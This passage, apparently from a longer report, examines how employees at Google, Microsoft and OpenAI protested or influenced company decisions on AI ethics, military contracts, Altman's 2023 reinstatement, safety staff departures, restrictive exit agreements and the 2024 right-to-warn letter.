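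Google did not reinstate her. It investigated her departure without publishing the findings and announced policy changes, including one that tied executives' pay to diversity goals, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). In February 2021 it put the team under a new centre led by Marian Croak, an engineering executive. It fired Mitchell the next day, according to *Google overhauls ethical AI team*. The company said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* adds that Google had introduced a review of research papers on "sensitive topics".

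The researchers clearly acted against their executives' wishes, so the episode meets the test of independence. It largely fails the test of effect, because Google kept building larger language models and tightened its control over what its researchers published. The paper did appear in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that companies hire AI ethicists partly because their expertise makes products look legitimate, and that employing them keeps their criticism under the company's control. If so, ethicists can withdraw their approval only by losing the job that made it valuable. Google may have lost some credibility with researchers, but it continued to recruit them.

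Staff in more ordinary jobs also depend on executives. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers, who coordinate the engineers and designers working on a product, and a survey of 303 more people in such roles. The managers said they upheld standards their leaders had set, although other employees tend to assume that product managers decide whether a product ships. They could run small reviews on their own but needed support from above to audit a system or delay its release. Where leaders were committed and the company had clear principles, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. An internal safeguard of this kind can be valuable, but it hardly constrains executives, because it depends on their support.

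### The Alphabet Workers Union

After the dismissals of November 2019, a colleague texted Duke, "We need a union now." Studies of technology workers suggest that this sequence was typical. *Unlikely Organizers* (2025), by JS Tan, Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo, examines why well-paid professionals organise. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), by Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, reports research indicating that taking part in protests over social and ethical issues strongly predicts involvement in labour organising. The correlation could arise because some people are more willing than others to do both. At Google, however, a protest about a client, the border agency, led to dismissals, which gave colleagues with no strong views about the agency a reason to worry about their own jobs.

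Recorded workplace actions by technology workers rose from one in 2012 to nearly 70 in 2021, according to Anway's *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power*. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for protests from 2010 to 2020 that involved at least two employees and a cause of wider public interest, and found more than 300. Only 25 concerned AI, and ten of those opposed particular contracts. Their collection relies on English-language news, and seven famous American companies account for 58% of it, so part of the growth may reflect reporters' growing interest in the subject.

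About 230 people announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, with support from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large national union. The Alphabet union had around 1,400 members by 2023, when Alphabet employed more than 180,000 people. It also admits contractors, who are not included in that figure, so its members made up well under 1% of the people who worked for Google.

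Sum and colleagues describe the Alphabet Workers Union as a minority union, whose members join and pay dues voluntarily but cannot negotiate a collective agreement. Google has no duty to bargain with it. Founding a minority union requires no election, and its members can take up ethical questions as well as pay. In March 2021, the CWA stopped paying for the fired engineers' private lawyer, arguing that the NLRB's own attorneys could handle the case.

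Contractors gained most from the union, since their pay and job security were far worse than those of Google's engineers. In January 2023, after a campaign by the contractors who rate the quality of Google's search results and advertisements, their employer raised their pay to between $14 and $14.50 an hour, still below the $15 minimum Google had set for many other contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a later report by the union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, documented the conditions of American workers who train and test AI models.

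Formal recognition did not guarantee a lasting gain. In April 2023 a team of YouTube Music contractors in Texas, employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 to join the union. The NLRB ruled that Google was also their employer, but Google refused to bargain. Cognizant laid the team off in February 2024, when its contract with Google ended. Google could replace the workers by changing suppliers, without firing anyone itself.

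### Layoffs and the engineer who objects alone

Until 2022 even the dismissed organisers could expect to find other work. Technology companies then cut about 165,000 jobs in 2022 and 264,000 in 2023, according to the website Layoffs.fyi. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, around 6% of its workforce, and Microsoft cut 10,000.

Ethics staff were among those who lost their jobs. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Microsoft closed one of its AI ethics teams and said it had moved individual workers into product teams. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites the shrinking of such teams as evidence that ethics workers are vulnerable when their standing depends on a single employer.

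Layoffs can also encourage organising. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 people who had organised technology workers at 28 American workplaces. Their reasons for wanting a union included layoffs and firings. But a worker on an H-1B visa, which ties the right to stay in the United States to a particular employer, takes a much greater risk by speaking out when few companies are hiring.

Engineers found it hard to act on ethical concerns even before the job market worsened. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses from May to August 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common concern, with 17 mentions, followed by privacy with 14, advertising with 13 and surveillance with 11. Respondents volunteered because they had a concern to describe, so these figures cannot show how common such concerns are. Their accounts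 are more useful as evidence of what happens when someone objects.

The result depended heavily on how much of the business the engineer questioned. When one engineer reported a fault in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated eagerly and corrected it. Another proposed a way to limit the tracking of workers' phones to when they were on site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but thought the fix was too much work. A third worked for a payday lender and considered its whole business wrong. He saw no point in raising this with the founders, because he would have been asking them to close the company.

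This may explain an apparent conflict with Miller and Coldicutt's British survey, in which most people who reported a harmful decision said it was resolved. A company can fix a fault or redesign a feature without giving up revenue, but ending a contract with an army or a border agency means losing revenue, which is closer to the payday lender's problem.

Some of the engineers interviewed refused the work. One moved to another project, which eased his conscience but didn't stop the original one. Another turned down a contract, learned that the company had hired someone else, and concluded that it might have been better to accept and do poor work. But a contractor heard that his client had cancelled a project after he resigned, and an engineer on hospital software made his manager reconsider a rushed update by saying that the company would have to fire him first. Other engineers took the work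 and deliberately did it badly. Only one of the 21 interviewees spoke of organising a union, and he had been trying to do it alone.

Software developers apparently regret projects much more often than they refuse them. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo surveyed 421 developers in 2024 (reported in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer*, 2026). More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". The question was hypothetical and broad enough to include some defensible security tools, so the 74% figure probably overstates how many would build a feature that flagrantly restricted freedoms.

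Employees who are hard to replace have more success when they protest. In June 2018 nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the work, the kind of concession that thousands of employees often failed to win by signing letters. By 2023, however, Google was selling an air-gapped cloud to governments.

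Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *No Simple Fix*, looked for this pattern in 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which an AI system had harmed workers who depended on the organisation using it. They checked whether the organisation had fixed the problem by correcting the system, ending its use or compensating the workers. The paper puts the overall share of fixes at 26%, but its detailed results imply 33 of the 71 incidents, or 46%. Employers fixed the problem in six of the seven cases where they used software to manage people with scarce skills or professional protections and those people or their colleagues responded. Workers without relevant expertise fared best when they went to court or to a regulator.

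The groups are very small, and news reports tend to miss private complaints that failed. The incidents also concern harm to the workers themselves, so they provide little evidence about whether staff can protect anyone else. They support the idea that the outcome of a complaint depends on how hard the employees are to replace as well as on the complaint's merits. This helps explain why layoffs weakened protest even among people who kept their jobs.

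### Sit-ins over Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The terms barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, as Breese explains in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026). Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli agencies, including the defence ministry, had access to Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects.

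In October 2021, more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees endorsed a public letter against the contract. Unlike the Maven signatories, they stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023.

On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine of them that evening. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50 by the organisers' count. The organisers said that some of the 50 had only been nearby, but Google said it had confirmed that every one was involved in disruptive activity. Sundar Pichai told staff that Google was a business and no place to "debate politics".

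At the $400,000 per person used earlier for Maven, replacing 50 employees would cost $20 million. If Google's share of the Nimbus contract was half, that is about 3% of the value of its share. Google accepted this cost, presumably because it expected the dismissals to discourage further protests. The dismissals also showed remaining staff that joining a sit-in was much riskier than signing a letter.

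The Nimbus contract was another obstacle. Google could let Maven expire, but leaving Nimbus or excluding the Israeli military would have meant breaking an agreement written to prevent both. Staff would have had far more influence before Google signed, but they did not know the terms then. The protest was independent of management and had no visible effect on the contract. Even if it had succeeded, Amazon was already supplying the same customer.

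### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft employees began a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. Microsoft also dismissed protesters. In October 2024 it fired two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 it removed two more who had interrupted its 50th-anniversary celebrations, one of them by shouting at Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI division. The following month Microsoft said that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

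On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered a second review nine days later. Protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company fired four employees over the August protests. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

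The timing suggests that The Guardian's reporting influenced Microsoft's decision more than the protests did. More than a year of protest had led to dismissals and a review that cleared the company, whereas the newspaper's investigation led to a decision in seven weeks. Smith said that a later review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, and he thanked the newspaper. His thanks are only limited evidence of its influence, because Microsoft had just fired protesters and had good reason to credit someone else.

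The Guardian and its partners relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources that included people at the company. Insiders therefore probably contributed most by disclosing what Microsoft was hosting, though these sources may not have belonged to the campaign. The protesters kept the subject in front of executives and the press, and the second review might have been slower or narrower without them.

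Press coverage alone had not led Google to end Nimbus. The project continued after the 2022 leak and after documents published in October 2025, which Breese says indicated that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to alert Israel if a court outside Israel ordered them to hand over Israeli data. Microsoft and Google may have responded differently because of what each had already promised. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so Smith could present the decision as enforcing an existing rule. He did not have to accept the protesters' main demand, to end all work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the defence ministry.

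The decision had a narrow effect, which was only partly due to staff, and it probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to The Guardian, the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's refusal caused the unit some delay and extra work, as Google's had for the Pentagon in 2018.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

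On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change with James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president. Six years earlier Hassabis had encouraged researchers to use their influence by choosing where to work. Hassabis and Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they do not rule out any type of product.

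Employees complained on internal message boards, some jokingly asking whether they were now the villains. Parul Koul, the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, criticised Google for abandoning the commitment without consulting its staff or the public. At a staff meeting later that month, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the change. Some DeepMind employees in London turned to a union. Employees did not walk out, and no petition came close to the 4,000 signatures gathered in 2018.

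Employees' fear of losing their jobs is one likely reason, after the Nimbus dismissals and two years of layoffs. Opinions had probably changed too, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military technology more respectable in the industry. Some of the strongest critics had already left, as Hirschman would have predicted. Employees also could not easily resist the change by withholding work, because deleting a promise creates no task for an engineer to refuse. They can refuse only when a particular contract arrives, and by then other colleagues may be willing to do the work.

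The pledge had been the protesters' most lasting achievement, but management had kept the power to rewrite it. It was difficult to persuade colleagues to object again. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her team about Nimbus. According to Breese, a senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She posted news articles in internal channels instead, but those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a rule against aggressive language. She resigned in October 2026.

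## OpenAI staff overturn their board's decision, November 2023

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and by late the following Tuesday the board had taken him back and most of its members had agreed to leave the board. The staff had won more in five days than Google's protesters had in years. No other group of AI employees has reversed such a large decision so quickly, though OpenAI's staff did so on behalf of the company's most powerful executive.

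### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) benefits all of humanity. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the board later decided that donations would not cover the cost. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay staff in equity.

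The nonprofit's board controlled this subsidiary. OpenAI said at the time that its mission came ahead of returns for investors, and that every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting this. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had thought the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The employees also had money at stake. They held profit participation units, a form of equity that SemiAnalysis valued at $10 million or more for key people. In November 2023, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close as early as the following month, according to *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor).

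### From dismissal to return

On 17 November four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: McCauley, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever was also OpenAI's chief scientist. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, the company's president, and three senior researchers resigned in support of Altman.

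Investors immediately began working to bring Altman back. On Saturday the board reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but it let a deadline pass. On Sunday Murati and other executives pressed the directors to reinstate Altman and step down, according to Fortune (2023). The board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

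The staff letter began circulating on Monday 20 November. Its signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that they resign and bring Altman and Brockman back. Otherwise, the signatories wrote, they "may choose to" leave for Microsoft, which did not commit anyone to leaving. An early copy obtained by Fox Business had more than 500 names, and Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, counted nearly 600, including Murati and Sutskever. Jones reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023) that the total had passed 700 by early evening.

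The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed the letter by the end of Monday. Other reports give 725 or 737, probably because they used earlier versions of the list. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), but every reported count is an overwhelming majority of the staff.

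The directors held out through Monday. On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at the same pay, and that night the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately return as directors, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

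### Why nearly everyone signed

Microsoft lowered the employees' thresholds, in Granovetter's sense, by removing much of the risk of signing. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff. Employees who lost their jobs at OpenAI could therefore expect new ones there, with the same colleagues and boss.

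It was less certain what would happen to their equity. Scott's public promise came after almost everyone had signed. In a private message that Siegler describes, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. Nadella later acknowledged in court that he had offered up to $29 billion (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Divided equally among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, although senior staff certainly held far more than recent recruits.

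The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, beyond having a safe place to go. On Monday, Jones's *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (2023) described the sale as effectively dead. According to Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, it was back on track as soon as Altman returned, and investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, citing Business Insider, quoted an employee who admitted that Altman was not the best chief executive but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A single anonymous employee can't show how common the motive was, but almost everyone who held equity had some reason to share it.

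As the list grew, staying off it also became riskier. When 500 people had signed, about 270 employees had not. By 747 signatures, only 23 had not, and anyone with a staff directory could work out who they were. Altman looked increasingly likely to return, and the senior executives had already sided with him. Business Insider reported, according to Wccftech, that some employees felt pressure to sign.

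The number of signatures can greatly overstate support, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 40% of employees want Altman back enough to sign whatever others do, another 35% will sign once a third of the company has, and another 22% will sign only once two-thirds have. After the first group signs, the second joins and brings the total to 75%. The third group then signs too, so the total reaches 97%, although only 40% would have signed on their own.

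### Sworn accounts of the motives

Several signatories later explained under oath why they had signed, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft over the company's shift away from its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and three days later signed the letter demanding his return. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified at the trial that he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that he had not been worried about losing his equity, which was worth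 about $4 billion by Lightcap's figures. He was hardly a disinterested witness, since at the time of his deposition he still held a stake in OpenAI and believed that the company was probably paying his lawyers.

Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". But she backed his return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

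Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, gave a different reason for signing. She feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

The witnesses may have described their motives favorably in these accounts, since wanting to save a company sounds better than wanting to save one's shares. Even so, two of the people who had done most to build the case against Altman signed the letter. By signing, they chose OpenAI with Altman over no OpenAI at all, and some of the other 745 signatories may have made the same choice.

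### The case for a check on the board

The crisis is the best evidence that staff are the strongest force in an AI company. The employees prevailed even though only the directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive. A nonprofit has no owners who can vote out directors, so nobody had an ordinary way to challenge a bad decision by the board.

Employees also had good grounds to object, because they saw their company collapsing and the board gave them almost no reasons for its decision. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers either. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Sutskever said that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process. He had relied on secondhand information from Murati without checking it with the other people involved. He had also not expected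 the staff to feel strongly either way, so the board was badly unprepared for their response.

The board also faced pressure from outside OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2023) called Microsoft "clearly the power player". The magazine explained that OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres, and that Nadella could have threatened to cut off its computing power or withhold the next instalment of Microsoft's investment. Nadella has denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

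The timing suggests that the letter mattered. Investors and executives had failed to restore Altman by Sunday night, but the board gave way the day after the staff signed. Still, the employees' leverage depended partly on Microsoft, which had made its offer only hours before the letter. Without that offer, the threat to leave would have been much weaker.

### The case that staff disabled a check

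The board's job included restraining the chief executive, and the directors believed he was preventing them from doing so. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal. Altman had also told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. His fee is a reason for caution about his view of OpenAI, but the general principle is hard to dispute.

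On this view, OpenAI's founders protected the board from investors but gave employees equity, and with it the same incentives as investors. A board can dismiss a chief executive only if the company can survive the dismissal. If the staff can leave en masse and their wealth depends on the company's commercial success, an executive who keeps raising the value of their shares is very hard to remove. Unvested equity usually weakens employees' threats to quit, but once Microsoft was prepared to replace it, it gave them a reason to press for Altman's return.

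Altman and his allies also worked for this result. He had gathered advisers at his home, including a communications consultant, to plan his return. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". She was relaying secondhand reports and did not specify how many people they called, but her account suggests that employees were hearing from Altman's side while the board said very little.

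When executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it could be consistent. A charity that exists to make AI safe might be right to close a company that was making it dangerous. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work if the same people had resumed it under Altman at Microsoft, beyond the nonprofit's control. Campbell's fear was therefore reasonable, and it shows how Microsoft's offer could lead even an employee worried about safety to help defeat the board.

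The letter fails the test of independence, the most important one here. The employees opposed the board, but they wanted what Altman, the senior executives and the largest investor already wanted, so their victory doesn't show that they could have beaten those executives. Public pressure played little part, which counts in the staff's favour. The letter easily passes the test of effect, even allowing for Microsoft's help.

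A refusal to work is usually weaker when the work can be done elsewhere, but here that strengthened the threat, because the employees were offering to take the work with them. It is doubtful whether they would have gone. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", and many people were relieved to stay. But the directors could not safely test it, because even if only one signatory in five had meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 150 people at once.

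The result has lasted. In March 2024 investigators hired by the new board concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he became a director again. OpenAI published no written report. Nadella had objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One was Diane Greene, who had defended Project Maven at Google. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board, according to GeekWire. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

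Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, and she was one of several safety staff who left in 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, must consider its mission along with the interests of all its stakeholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has its own board, but by May 2026 seven of its eight members, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

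## Resignations at OpenAI and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

OpenAI's safety researchers lost much of their influence when Altman returned in November 2023. The three directors who lost their seats had all been concerned with the long-term dangers of AI. By August 2024, almost half of the researchers working on those dangers had left. They had not planned their departures together, and few had much bargaining power, but some later exposed OpenAI's exit contracts and opposed its restructuring.

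### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The usual methods rely on people judging a system's answers, which stops working once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The team planned to build an AI system that could do this research about as well as a person, and then apply enormous computing power to it.

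OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The share was based on what the company had in July 2023, so it would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If the company's computing power had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been a tenth of the 2024 total and a twentieth of the 2025 total. The wording also left the timing open. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

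Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

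Five of these people said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts may be right. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and his researchers lost him as an advocate because he voted against Altman and never returned to work after Altman came back.

### The departures

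Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Sutskever did not criticise the company in public, but Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". According to Fast Company, Leike was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

Leike's resignation drew attention to the broken promise, but OpenAI responded by disbanding the team he had wanted to strengthen and reassigning its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that they would put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role and left in August.

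OpenAI formed a safety and security committee in late May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI security, to its board. In September it put Kolter in charge of the committee and gave the committee authority to delay model releases. The criticism probably encouraged these steps, but none of them gave the safety researchers the computing power they had asked for.

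Others had left before Leike. William Saunders, a research engineer, resigned in February. He told The New York Times that he had not signed up to release products first and fix them afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance, resigned in April. In 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety". Altman said he agreed, but Kokotajlo saw little change. He told his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

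*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people working on the long-term risks of AI fell from about 30 to 16. Kokotajlo said that people had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". He could not speak for everyone's motives, and some may have had other reasons for leaving, but the losses were concentrated in one small field.

OpenAI could easily absorb such losses. Replacing 14 people at $5 million each would have cost $70 million, less than 0.1% of the company's $86 billion valuation, if OpenAI wanted to replace them at all. A refusal to work hurts an employer only if it wants the work done, and OpenAI's executives had been denying the Superalignment team resources for months. Unlike the loss of product engineers, which delays a product, the loss of researchers who study the dangers of future systems may even speed up the next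 release a little.

The departures had a drawback, because methods developed by safety researchers also help stop current models from writing malware or producing abusive material. Leike, Schulman and Todor Markov all joined Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. They continued their safety research there, but Anthropic was also developing more powerful models, and OpenAI had another reason to fear falling behind.

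Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, thought OpenAI's safety staff were worrying about the wrong things. They considered AI's threat to humanity overhyped and argued that human-level AI was decades away, a view that has since lost much ground. The safety researchers clearly acted independently of their executives, but they represented one school of thought within AI and should not be treated as speaking for the whole workforce.

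### How the exit agreements worked

Almost none of the people who left OpenAI in early 2024 explained why in any detail. Much of their pay had come as equity. Employees can normally keep vested shares when they leave, which makes them freer to quit, but OpenAI had made keeping them conditional on staying silent.

The process had four steps:

1. A departing employee received a letter stating that anyone with vested equity had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. The blogger Hasnain quotes the wording, which the news site Vox had obtained.
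2. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade the former employee to criticise OpenAI for life.
3. The terms also required secrecy. As *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records, anyone who even acknowledged the agreement's existence was breaking it.
4. People who refused to sign would forfeit their vested equity, and people who signed but later criticised the company could lose it too.

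Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that some people had only a week to decide. A lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

The parts reinforced one another. The threat to equity let OpenAI deter critics without suing them, which is slow and attracts attention, and the secrecy kept former employees from warning their old colleagues or telling a journalist. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat could work without being carried out. Someone with $1.7 million at stake who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing it by posting a critical comment would face an expected loss of $170,000.

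Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million (TIME puts it at about $2 million) and made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he did not yet know what he would say. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but unlike anyone who had accepted the non-disparagement clause, he could say publicly that he had turned down money to avoid it.

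Vox revealed the terms in mid-May, just as Leike was publishing his criticism. On 18 May Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision on equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. On 22 May Vox published company documents that included a termination letter signed by Kwon and incorporation papers from April 2023 signed by Altman. Altman's signature makes his explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read every provision.

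Current employees questioned Altman and other executives about the contract at a meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the language from its exit papers and released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release excluded agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

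Past and present employees had therefore helped to overturn a five-year-old practice in about a week. They could not have done it so quickly without the press, but the press depended on people who leaked documents or, like Kokotajlo, had refused the agreement, so it is hard to divide the credit. OpenAI also lost fairly little by giving up a power it said it had never used, at a time when using it would have been disastrous for recruitment. The concession should last longer than Google's weapons pledge, because hundreds of former employees now held a written assurance about their own property.

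### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the terms, a group of current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew far more than the public about the abilities and dangers of their systems, had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and had only weak duties to tell governments what they knew. They said that until governments supervised the companies effectively, insiders would be among the few people who could hold them to account.

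Ordinary whistleblower law offered employees little protection because it mainly covers reports of illegal activity. For example, a company might promise to test a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skip the test to meet a launch date. If no law requires the test, an employee who reveals this may have no defence if the company treats the disclosure as a breach of confidentiality, because the danger they report involves no illegal activity. California narrowed this gap in 2025.

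The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or retaliate against such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
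3. It would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies. It would leave employees some room to decide that the internal process had failed, and some would decide wrongly or reveal details that helped a competitor. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore have limited public disclosures by setting up the process described in the second principle.

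Thirteen people signed, six of them anonymously:

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
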